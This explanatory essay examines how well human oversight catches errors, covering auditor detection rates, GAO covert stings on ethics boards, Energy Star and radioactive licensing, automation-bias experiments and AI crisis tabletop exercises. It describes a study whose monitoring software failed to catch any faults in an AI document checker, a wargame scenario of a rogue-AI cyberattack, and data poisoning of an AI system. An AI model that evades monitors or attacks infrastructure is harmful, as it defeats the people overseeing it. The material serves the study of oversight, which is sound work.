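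Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the effect as mainly a shift in how much evidence people want before they report a target. Researchers separate this threshold from a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets, which they measure as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The Eastmere auditor's d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. An auditor with the same d′ and a stricter threshold might catch 60% of faults and wrongly flag 3% of sound files. At a 1% base rate, precision would then rise from 7.5% to about 17%, but the auditor would miss 40 faults in 10,000 files instead of 20. The ability is the same, and which threshold is better depends on the cost of a missed fault compared with a wasted check.

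Reviewers may also miss rare faults because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) report a study of 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter shifts might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious. The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Auditors who see plenty of hasty reviews could still miss a suppressed legal memo if such memos are rare.

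It is less clear that the effect applies to case files, because auditors have to decide whether something counts as a fault as well as spot it. Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which people sorted items into categories without being told whether they were right. When one category became rare, people often stretched it to include borderline items, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect. Auditors also rarely get feedback, so at a well-run agency, where faults are rare, they might start to report borderline conduct, such as an officer phoning the claimant before reading the file. An exercise in which 10% of files are faulty could therefore overstate or understate how readily auditors report faults in real work.

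### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have a partial remedy in *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the weapon learns at once that it was fictional, and the system records every hit and miss. Under EU rules, many airports must retrain screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and the screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

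Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of images unrealistic when the weapon was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

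The airport's average hit rate was 88%. Since an unrealistic weapon is generally easier to spot, Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how many real weapons screeners would find. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected images also do better in a certification test. Similarly, a score in a governance exercise might rank two auditors correctly while greatly overstating how many real faults each would find.

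Scores can also be hard to compare over time. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the agency responsible for airport screening may replace images that screeners find easily with harder ones. This makes the test better, but a flat hit rate could then hide real improvement by screeners. GAO also found that the agency had switched the system off on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because the software was incompatible, and that nearly 14% of airports submitted no results in the 2013 fiscal year.

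As evidence that the fake weapons help people find real ones, Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that had adopted the system. Their own experiments suggest that this benefit is limited. Students searched a screen for two rare letters, and the researchers planted extra examples. When every planted example was the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter elsewhere but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often.

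A letter on a screen is much simpler than a bomb or a bad case file, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether a varied set of weapons would help people find weapons in general. Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions an experiment in which bursts of common targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms, a serious problem at a base rate of 1%. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases among mammograms worked no better than having two people read each mammogram.

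### Invented claims in a real queue

Eastmere could test its officers in a similar way by adding invented claims to the 200 that its AI model flags each fortnight. Some would have a high fraud score and a letter deep in the file that explains the income, so a careful officer would release the payment. Others would need to be fraudulent, because otherwise an officer who released every payment would get full marks.

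For the hospital study, Evans and colleagues had to invent names, numbers and medical histories, link them to the images and stop any reading from becoming an official report. They also needed approval from an ethics board and written consent from the radiologists. The radiologists learned that a case was invented only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. Eastmere would need all of this, as well as someone to answer the phone when an officer rings an invented claimant. The agency would also have to keep the invented claims out of its published statistics and out of any data used to retrain the model.

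Two invented claims a fortnight would make up about 1% of the queue and provide 52 results a year. If the officers handled 40 out of 50 correctly, the true rate could be from 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to detect a disastrous review process, but not to rank the four officers, each of whom would see only 13 invented claims a year. It would be unfair to send an officer for retraining because of a low score, as airports do with screeners.

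Properly reviewing two planted claims would also take 52 minutes a fortnight from a team that is already almost seven hours short, so two real claimants would lose a proper review. An agency in Eastmere's position should fix the staffing first, since existing records show that the officers can't do the work.

### A hundred errors that made no difference

A low score can mislead as much as a high one. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment with an AI system that checks a company's documents for unrecorded debts. The researchers generated 120 bundles, each with ten related files from a fictional manufacturer, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. Twenty bundles were clean, and the other 100 each had one planted error. The errors covered five types, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence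 of dates, and four levels of difficulty, with five bundles for each combination. The researchers also ran the system on a clean version of each faulty bundle, making 220 runs in all.

The system reported no errors in any of them. Its hit rate was zero out of 100 and its false-alarm rate was zero out of 120, so a manager who looked only at false alarms would have thought it worked well. The researchers had deliberately chosen an early system with two known defects. One part identified each document's type but didn't pass it on, so the next part read bank statements and shipping papers as if they were invoices. Another part was supposed to compare documents with one another but received nothing to compare.

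Boston and colleagues had hoped that separate monitoring software, which watched how the system worked, would still behave differently when a bundle contained an error, but it didn't. The monitor that raised the most alerts produced about 46 on every run, because the system misread the same documents whether or not one of them contained a wrong total. By the usual measures, its hit rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%. The defects hid all the planted errors because they affected every run in the same way, regardless of the documents' contents. A defect that appeared only with long documents, for example, would have hidden only some of the errors.

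The monitoring software also raised 243 alerts that it classed as critical, but 220 of them came from a fault that nobody had planted. The simulator had counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system, so it expected 20 documents in each bundle when there were only ten. Boston and colleagues acknowledge this, yet their summary presents the result as the discovery of a gap in the system. They sensibly advise checking that the parts of a system are properly connected before measuring how well it detects errors. But they tested only one system and already knew its main defects, so the experiment is limited evidence that their monitoring would diagnose an unfamiliar one.

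The system missed the easiest errors, which were large discrepancies, as completely as the subtle ones. This suggests a broken process rather than a lack of skill. A trainer can plant one or two glaring faults to detect this kind of problem. If five auditors all overlook a million-dollar payment to a claimant who is owed a hundred dollars, the trainer should check whether they received the right files before drawing conclusions about their ability.

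### Outside the answer key

An auditor's hit rate on planted faults can be used to estimate how many unplanted faults remain only if the two kinds are equally easy to find. Suppose an auditor finds 80% of the planted faults and also finds eight that nobody planted. If the 80% rate applies to unplanted faults too, there should be 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 of them, with two still undiscovered. If the auditor's hit rate for unplanted faults is only 20%, there should be 40, with 32 undiscovered. A scorer who relies on the answer key will also count the eight as false alarms until somebody checks them, so the auditor may lose marks for finding them.

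An auditor may also score a hit through bad reasoning. For example, an auditor could flag claim 0413 because the claimant's income jumped and the payment looks fraudulent. The file is on the list of planted faults, so the auditor earns a point for repeating the officer's mistake. Asking auditors to explain each flag in one sentence would expose this, but scorers would then have to judge the explanations, and experts don't always agree on the right answer.

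The score also measures only detection. Michigan's appeal judges would have scored very well in an exercise, but the automatic fraud decisions continued for more than a year after one of them spotted the problem. At Eastmere, a scorer could also record how long the agency takes to pay the person who filed claim 0413 after the auditor's report arrives.

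## Can invented applicants and case files expose weak oversight?

Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) have invented whole companies and sent their applications to real overseers. These tests show whether overseers check what applicants tell them. Other researchers have studied whether people resist an AI system's advice, using experiments in which people judge files with the system's help and some of the advice is bad.

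### A fake ethics board and a fake device company

Before a US company can test an experimental drug or medical device on people, an ethics panel called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the study. Universities run many of these boards, but others are private companies that charge for reviews. At the request of a congressional subcommittee, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to deceive this review system between January 2008 and March 2009. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), the testimony of the GAO director in charge, describes three linked tests.

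GAO investigators invented a review board, gave it a rented mailbox as an address, and registered it online with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). They made little effort to be convincing. One registration gave an address in "Chetesville, AZ", according to ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, and the fake board's president was a three-legged dog named Trooper, according to Medical Device Daily (2009). GAO then advertised the board as "HHS approved" and promised "Fast Approval!" Six real companies contacted the board. One sent documents about a trial involving invasive surgery and asked the board to approve another clinic as a test site. GAO turned the company away and destroyed the documents.

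GAO next invented a medical device company. A company that wants federal money for research on people must give HHS an "assurance", a promise to follow the ethical rules, and must name the board that will review its studies. GAO's company named GAO's board. HHS approved the assurance and listed the company in a public directory, although the law requires the department to consider whether the board is adequate. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, which left each of them about 50 minutes per form if they did nothing else.

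Finally, the device company sent a proposed study to three real, private boards. Its product was a gel called Adhesiabloc, and the study would involve pouring a litre of liquid into a woman's abdomen after surgery. GAO forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher and claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the product.

Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, asked for small changes, including a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. Its members then unanimously approved the study, and their minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". A search of the FDA's public database would have found no clearance for the device. The other two boards asked for the results of the animal tests and for details of the surgery, which the investigators lacked the expertise to invent. A member of one of these boards called the study the "riskiest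 thing I've ever seen on this board".

None of the three boards, including those that refused the study, questioned the CV or the licence. The licence was dated 1990, and Virginia makes doctors renew theirs every two years, as a member of Congress pointed out at a U.S. House hearing. If GAO had attached the same licence to a sensible study, all three boards might have approved it. A covert test can therefore reveal more than who passed and who failed if the testers plant several faults and record which ones each reviewer notices.

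The earlier deceptions also made the later one easier. Staff at one of the boards that refused said the HHS assurance number on the device company's website had made the company seem credible. HHS officials told GAO that the assurance process offered no meaningful protection against manipulation, but outsiders who saw the number had no way to know that.

### One approval out of three

Coast's approval shows that a dangerous study could get past a real board, but it is weak evidence of how many other boards would have approved it. GAO had looked for boards with light paperwork, and Kutz told the hearing that a coupon from Coast for a free review had also influenced the choice. The FDA had sent Coast a warning letter several months earlier for misusing a fast-track review procedure. Erica Heath, the president of another review company, complained in Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting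 Through* (2009) that GAO had picked "the low-hanging fruit of the industry".

Even if GAO had chosen the three boards at random, one approval would be compatible with a true approval rate between about 1% and 91%. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* quotes a speaker who estimated that "if there is 10% bad IRBs", a million people would be at risk. GAO's test provides no basis for choosing 10% over 2% or 40%.

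GAO's choice of easy targets still suited its purpose, since a dishonest company would also look for the most lenient board and needs only one approval. If, say, 5% of boards would approve a dangerous study, a company that applied to 20 boards in turn would have a 64% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.95^20). The FDA had considered making researchers disclose earlier refusals, but the government dropped the idea in 2006. Without such a rule, a company that careful boards turn down can keep applying until it reaches one of the few careless ones.

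GAO also made the test easier by avoiding in-person contact. According to Kutz, all contact was online or by email or fax, and a phone call, meeting or site visit would have exposed the investigators' ignorance. Coast disputes this and says there were phone calls. So the result may not apply to overseers who visit applicants.

It also does not show that patients would have received the gel. An FDA official told the hearing that such a risky device would also have needed the FDA's approval. But that safeguard relied on the company to apply, and a company that lies to its review board about having clearance would be unlikely to do so.

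### Was it fair to deceive the board?

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told Congress that GAO had committed fraud against an innocent company. He argued that only the executive branch may run a sting, and only with reason to suspect a crime. He had spent five weeks defending the company, which had paid more than $100,000 and would have to lay off at least five people. He thought Congress should have called a conference of industry leaders and regulators to discuss what needed fixing. In April the FDA sent Coast another warning letter, and the company soon shut down and passed its trials to other boards.

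Dueber's alternative would have worked quite well for the government half of the test, because anyone could have learned by asking that HHS didn't check whether registrations were true. HHS officials readily admitted this, and Heath pointed out that registration was never meant to be an approval.

Asking Coast directly would have been much less useful, because the company advertised a "triple check" for quality and Dueber still maintained at the hearing that the gel was safe. Coast would also have behaved differently if it had known about the test. After the subcommittee requested documents in February 2009, a team at Coast took three or four hours to establish that the applicant company, its phone numbers and the licence were false. The board could have made these checks all along, and only a secret test could show that it didn't. Coast later conceded, in a statement quoted by ProPublica,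 "We were mistaken despite the best of intentions".

After a secret test, investigators still have to decide whether to name the overseer that failed it. Kutz called Coast only "IRB 1" in his written testimony, which is fairer to its employees, since the company may have been no worse than its competitors. But Coast was responsible for about 70 trials at the time, and the people enrolled in them had good reason to want its name. A reasonable compromise is to tell the overseer first, have someone else recheck its active approvals immediately, and publish the name if it can't or won't fix the problem.

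### Fifteen certificates for imaginary products

GAO's test of Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, is a better model for learning why oversight fails. According to *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 products. The programme certified 15, rejected two and hadn't decided on three when the investigation ended.

One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, which GAO described as "easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". An automated system checked the application's efficiency figures, which were plausible, and officials said that probably nobody had read the description. Another of the 15 was an air cleaner. The photo of it on the manufacturer's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

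The 20 products were varied enough to show which safeguard worked:

| Check on the product | Certified | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No independent verification required | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Verification required, and officials checked it with a third party | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Verification required, but officials took the company's word | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Verification required, but officials never replied | 0 | 0 | 1 |

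Officials rejected the two products for which they consulted a third party and gave the label to every other product they decided on. Two rejections are a tiny sample, but the reason for each is clear. For example, GAO claimed that a laboratory had tested its ventilating fan, and an official asked the laboratory and learned that it had not. Asking the applicant does little to expose a lie. When a dehumidifier's efficiency looked too good, an official emailed the fictional manufacturer to ask if the figure was right, and accepted the answer.

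GAO did not test what happens after a product goes on sale. Officials pointed out that competitors report exaggerated claims and that the programme tests some products from shops. These later checks may catch a bad refrigerator, although earlier government reports had found them weak. They help less when the decision itself causes the harm, as when an agency stops someone's benefits.

### Testing the same regulator three times

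GAO has also tested controls on radioactive material, which terrorists could use in a "dirty bomb" that spreads it with ordinary explosives. GAO has run these tests repeatedly, which makes it possible to see whether fixes lasted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers in some states, and state regulators license them in the others.

| Report | What GAO tried | What stopped it | What got through |
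|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Licence applications from two companies that existed only on paper | One state's plan to visit the office | An NRC licence, which GAO altered to remove the limit on quantity; two suppliers then offered to sell |
| 2016 | Licence applications from three companies with empty rented premises | Scrutiny during two site visits | One licence, which GAO used to secure commitments to sell it a more dangerous total quantity |
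| 2022 | Orders with counterfeit licences | Detection of one counterfeit | Purchases from two suppliers; GAO refused the deliveries |

In the first test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007), the licence arrived about four weeks after the application. The NRC suspended licensing while it decided what to fix, and NRC and state regulators later began visiting all unknown applicants. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) suggests that these visits worked only when the visiting official was curious. GAO had left its premises empty, with nothing to make them look like a business. Two officials were suspicious enough that GAO got no licence, but a third accepted the investigators' assurances. An audit that checked only whether the visits took place would have missed this failure and counted all three as successes.

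The other weakness was that sellers didn't confirm licences with the regulator. A supplier admitted this to GAO's investigators in 2007, and sellers still weren't checking when investigators placed the orders described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the investigators made the counterfeit licences from images found online. A proposed rule would have made sellers check, but the commissioners split 2–2 in 2024 and had taken no further action by March 2026.

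The three tests do not form a simple trend, because in the latest one GAO forged its licences instead of applying for them. Its result therefore does not show whether site visits had improved since 2016. To find out whether a repair has held, testers need to repeat the original attempt as well as try new ones.

### An invented applicant for an AI certificate

The same method would also work for testing companies that audit or certify AI systems. A tester could invent the vendor of Eastmere's fraud model and apply for a certificate. The application could contain accuracy results for an older version of the model, a report attributed to a real laboratory that never tested it, and a human review procedure that needs more hours than the staff have. The tester would record which of these problems the certifier notices, whether it contacts the laboratory, and whether anyone asks to see the system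 working. If the certifier approves the model, the tester would have to withdraw the application before the vendor appears in a public register.

A random sample of certifiers is best for estimating how many are careless, while the cheapest and fastest few are best for finding out whether a bad vendor could get a certificate. The tester should expect document checks to be weaker than they were in 2009. GAO gave up on two review boards because answering their technical questions would have taken too much research and expertise. A language model can now draft plausible animal-test results or an incision diagram in minutes, so reviewers who ask good questions may also need to confirm the answers with somebody else.

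### Do people correct an AI system's advice?

Unlike the ethics boards, an officer at Eastmere receives every case with an AI system's advice already attached. People may rely on such advice too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*, or reject it too readily, which they call *algorithm aversion*. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and requires their providers to enable awareness of automation bias. An experiment from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, suggests that awareness may not help much.

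Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 528 volunteers to act as applicants for jobs or loans. The volunteers did sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay in a game with real money. Because the volunteers were real people, the researchers knew how well each had performed, which nobody can know about a fictional CV. The researchers then trained AI models to predict performance. The "generic" models used facts including gender and nationality, while the "fair" models ignored those two. The generic models favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

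Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well. Those with AI saw how the model graded each characteristic and could ignore its advice. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

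The warning made no visible difference, since people followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. This bias disappeared when they used the fair model, and they favoured men when they used the generic one. The fair model did not remove their preference for Germans.

Even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, however, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But a weak influence can matter if it always favors the same group. If the AI favors the man in 1,000 pairs of equally good candidates, and reviewers choose him 55% of the time, 550 men and 450 women get jobs. A manager who noticed that reviewers often disagreed with the AI could easily conclude that oversight was working.

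The experiment is a hard test of oversight in one respect, because the professionals earned money for picking good performers but not for preventing discrimination. Most would have earned more by following either model completely. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Overseers who had that guidance and a duty to use it might do better.

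Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own prejudices. Their results support this only in part. Overriding the model let people act on their existing biases, but personal preferences affected choices about as much without AI as with it.

Results from other experiments differ on how strongly people follow advice. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who gave people in the Netherlands predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. The 605 participants in the first experiment followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. In the second, the 904 participants were more inclined to accept a low prediction when the teacher was from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not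 find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues found a much stronger influence in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose among invented job candidates for 16 occupations, with advice from a simulated AI. People who received no advice, or unbiased advice, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people also favoured it, choosing its candidates up to 90% of the time.

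One possible reason for the difference is that the invented candidates were about equally qualified, which left little besides the advice to decide between them. The applicants in the European experiment differed in education, income and interview scores. Eastmere could test this explanation by including some invented claims in which the evidence plainly contradicts the model, as the employer's letter does in claim 0413, and others in which the evidence is finely balanced. Officers who do well on the first kind could still follow the model on nearly all of the second.

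### Which oversight design works better?

Everyone with AI in the European experiment saw explanations and could override the advice, so the experiment can't show what either feature contributes. It does show that a warning, an explanation and the freedom to disagree together were not enough. Researchers have to vary one feature at a time to compare designs properly.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos varied when people saw AI advice in an experiment with 199 participants. Some received the advice with an explanation, while others had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These extra steps made people less likely to follow wrong advice than explanations alone did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. An agency that chose software based on staff preferences might therefore choose a less effective design.

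Eastmere could hide each fraud score until the officer has made a provisional decision. But officers would still know that the model had flagged every claim in their queue, which is itself a form of advice. Mixing in some unflagged claims would make the first decision more independent, but it would also add work.

An explanation can even make a wrong suspension easier. If the screen shows that claim 0413 scored 91 because the claimant's income jumped, the officer has a ready-made reason to suspend the payment. The explanation describes the model correctly, but the reason for the jump appears only on page 31 of the file. Listing the documents that the model didn't read would probably be more useful.

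A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers have the same habits, because they will miss the same things. The second may also relax on seeing the first one's signature. If two people each miss 30% of errors independently, both will miss only 9%, but all three ethics boards overlooked the forged licence, even though they worked separately and two were otherwise thorough. It would be better to give the second reviewer a different job, such as phoning the claimant.

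Overriding the advice also has to be as easy as accepting it. Michigan's consultants suggested having a manager approve each disagreement with the computer. A fairer rule would require the same written reasons for suspending a payment as for releasing it. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend reviewing the overrides, since they can introduce bias as well as correct it.

None of these designs can do much for an officer who has 14 seconds per claim. *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, quotes Ben Green, a professor there, making this point about human overseers with tight schedules and many cases. An experiment should compare the designs at the pace of an ordinary week, because giving Eastmere's officers 26 minutes per claim would test an arrangement that the agency doesn't have. It would need about 290 reviews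 of each design to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% correct.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a correct decision. In hiring, the provider of an AI system may use a statistical measure of fairness, while EU discrimination law relies more on context and judges' intuition. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this difference makes it hard to tell whether automation bias has distorted an overseer's decision. An answer key that separates facts from judgements avoids part of this difficulty.

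### Does human oversight legitimize flawed systems?

Green thinks the problem is worse than overseers missing some errors. In a 2022 survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, he argued that people can't reliably do what the policies require. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem acceptable, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

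The GAO tests closely parallel Green's second step. HHS had not verified the device company's claims, but the HHS assurance number still impressed a careful ethics board. At Eastmere, 200 signed declarations could give the fraud model similar credibility if a judge or journalist asked whether a person had made each decision. The officer who signed after 14 seconds would then be the obvious person to blame, although the manager had set a workload that nobody could complete.

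The claim that people can't provide effective oversight is less well supported. Michigan's investigators probably caught some of the computer's errors, but far from all of them. Officials blocked GAO's fan by checking with a laboratory, and two site visits kept a fictional company from getting radioactive material. In these cases the overseers had a specific fact to check and a source other than the applicant. Policies that only require a human to "review" an algorithm's output often provide neither.

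Oversight may also have value beyond correcting errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, discusses accountability and empathy as forms of fairness. A claimant whose payment has stopped may want to speak to someone who can listen and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the model. This is a good reason to have people at Eastmere, provided they have the power to restart the payment, but it is not a reason to rely on them to catch the model's errors.

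Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit the justification to public review. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. He cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect AI advice. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for the law to require such tests.

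Invented files are well suited to exposing weak oversight because an agency can run them before any claimant depends on the result. Eastmere could give its officers two weeks of fictional claims, with the usual phone calls and two hours a day, and count how many wrongful suspensions they prevent. If they prevent few, the agency shouldn't cite the officers' signatures as a reason to trust the model.

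## What do wargames and tabletop exercises reveal about AI crises?

Governments and companies rehearse crises with games because nobody can slip an invented national emergency into a cabinet's normal work as an agency can slip invented claims into an officer's queue. These games are good at exposing missing powers and unassigned duties. They are poor evidence of how likely a crisis is or how it would end, and their organizers can unintentionally shape the findings.

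### Three cabinets and a fictional AI champion

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises with senior government policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Between 15 and 20 officials attended each session and played members of a cabinet. The research organization RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

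In the first of the crisis's two turns, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, which gave ministers some influence over the company. But acting against it meant admitting their own failure and harming a strategic asset. The second turn introduced a competing model that was just as capable and had few safety constraints. It was *open-weight*, meaning that anyone could download and run it, so the ministers' influence over FlowGPT's developer did not help them contain it.

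The officials debated when a wave of attacks turns from a routine problem into a national crisis. They also discussed how hard to press the developer, whether to restrict access to its model, and whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

Shamir and colleagues report both what went wrong in the sessions and what participants thought governments should do about it:

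| What went wrong | What participants recommended |
|---|---|
| Officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding | Agree in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis |
| They had only the developer's account of the model's risks | Build independent capacity to evaluate AI, and use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers |
| They could not tell which systems to protect first | Review how exposed infrastructure and government systems are to attacks that use AI |
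| International negotiations were too slow | Set up arrangements between countries that can start quickly |

The evidence in the left-hand column varies in strength. The officials actually did delay over definitions. Their dependence on the developer comes more from the scenario, because players have no independent assessment of a fictional model unless the organizers write one. The lack of information about exposed systems could be a fact about the three countries or a gap in the briefing papers. Asking the national agencies whether they have a review of exposed systems would show which it is.

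The recommendations are informed opinions from people who might have to manage a real crisis, but the exercises did not test them. An agreed threshold could even delay action. If the trigger were ten hospitals offline, a cabinet might wait while nine hospitals and the country's largest bank were down. Organizers could test this by giving a threshold to some cabinets in future exercises but not to others, then comparing how long each takes to act.

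### How much can one game establish?

Suppose Eastmere's managers play a game in which the vendor updates the fraud model on a Friday evening. By Saturday morning the new version has stopped 3,000 payments. The operations manager says IT will switch it off. The head of IT replies that only the vendor can do that under the contract, and the vendor's support line is closed until Monday.

Playing this once is enough, even if the managers weren't typical or the update wasn't realistic, because anyone can then read the contract and call the number. One game can also reveal a move the designers hadn't considered. For example, the person playing the vendor might offer to restore the payments immediately if Eastmere gives up its right to compensation. Eastmere's lawyers could then prepare for such an offer, even though nobody knows how often a vendor would make it.

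A claim about what cabinets usually do needs many more games. If something happens in all three sessions, the 95% confidence interval for how often it would happen runs from 29% to 100%. Even that range understates the uncertainty for the European exercises, because the three cabinets faced the same scenario and were not a random sample of governments. Counting the 45 to 60 officials separately wouldn't help much, since people in the same room influence one another. More games also can't show how likely the attack is, because the designers put it in every one.

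Repeating a scenario with new players at least shows which reactions recur. RAND has done this in a series of exercises in which participants play the US president's senior national security advisers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a scenario about a cyberattack by rogue AI. Participants badly needed to know who or what was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* covers six runs of a scenario in which American intelligence first reports that China plans to spend $200 billion to develop artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading US company that claims to have reached that goal asks the government for direct support. Participants stressed that the government must be able to understand advanced AI at home and abroad.

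That conclusion closely resembles the European one, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. RAND organized all of these exercises, and each scenario depends on something players can't easily verify, such as the source of an attack or a company's claims about its own model. Players who can't verify the central fact will naturally ask for a better way to do so. They may well be right, but a different designer could have written a crisis in which the facts were clear and the government lacked the legal power to act on them.

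To compare two arrangements properly, researchers would assign groups to them at random and count each session as one observation. If half of all cabinets act in the first turn, and an agreed threshold would raise this to 80%, a study would need about 39 sessions of each version to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. At 15 senior officials a session, that is nearly 1,200 people, which no government is likely to provide.

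### Who chooses the crisis?

An organizer's interests influence which problem the players have to solve. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of the US House of Representatives practised responding to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan in July 2026. By contrast, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are privately working through what the public and politicians would do after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

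The companies' planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move fast to shut down AI, and they focus mainly on educating members of Congress before that happens. OpenAI told Curi that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Companies have every reason to prepare for a political backlash, but a game about the backlash won't show whether a company could have stopped the attack or how quickly it would tell the government what its model had done.

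Sponsors with no commercial interest can influence findings too. The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI models for the British government, helped to develop the European exercises, and one of the exercises' main recommendations was that governments need independent capacity to evaluate AI. The recommendation is sensible, and nothing suggests that the institute steered anyone towards it, but sceptics would find it more persuasive if exercises that the institute hadn't helped to design also led to it.

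The briefing determines what players can discover. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, prepared a crisis exercise for an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The facilitators' briefing, *AI & Cyber* (2025), is marked "Do not distribute to the players". It describes a concealed opening phase in which attackers get into position, followed by attacks from opportunists and then from a state-sponsored group. The fictional victims include Northgate National Airport and the company Novatrade Capital, and the attackers' methods include poisoning the data used to train an AI system. Players who already know about the poisoned data can practise replacing the model, but those who don't must work out that the model is the problem, which is a much harder test and could easily take up the whole session.

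Where players sit can affect an exercise as much as what they know. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a NATO exercise in which participants joined from Poland or remotely from their home countries and struggled to coordinate their responses across time zones. One observer said that government ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Bringing everyone to the same conference room would have been more convenient but would probably have hidden this weakness.

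The people who run a game also affect what others learn from it. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies competing to develop powerful AI. Three senior facilitators reflected on 43 games and concluded, among other things, that governments would always be catching up with the effects of the previous generation of AI. Few AI games have been run so many times. But the lessons come from the facilitators' recollections, and a game's rules about how fast technology advances partly determine whether governments can keep up. A written record of each group's decisions would make it easier to separate what players chose from what the rules made almost certain.

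Some exercises produce a document that others can use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran the 2024 exercise at Microsoft's offices and another later that year. In January 2025 it published a playbook that drew on both, a voluntary guide to sharing information about security incidents that involve AI. The playbook is a practical result, but it is not evidence that companies would share more information in a real attack.

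### Millennium Challenge 2002

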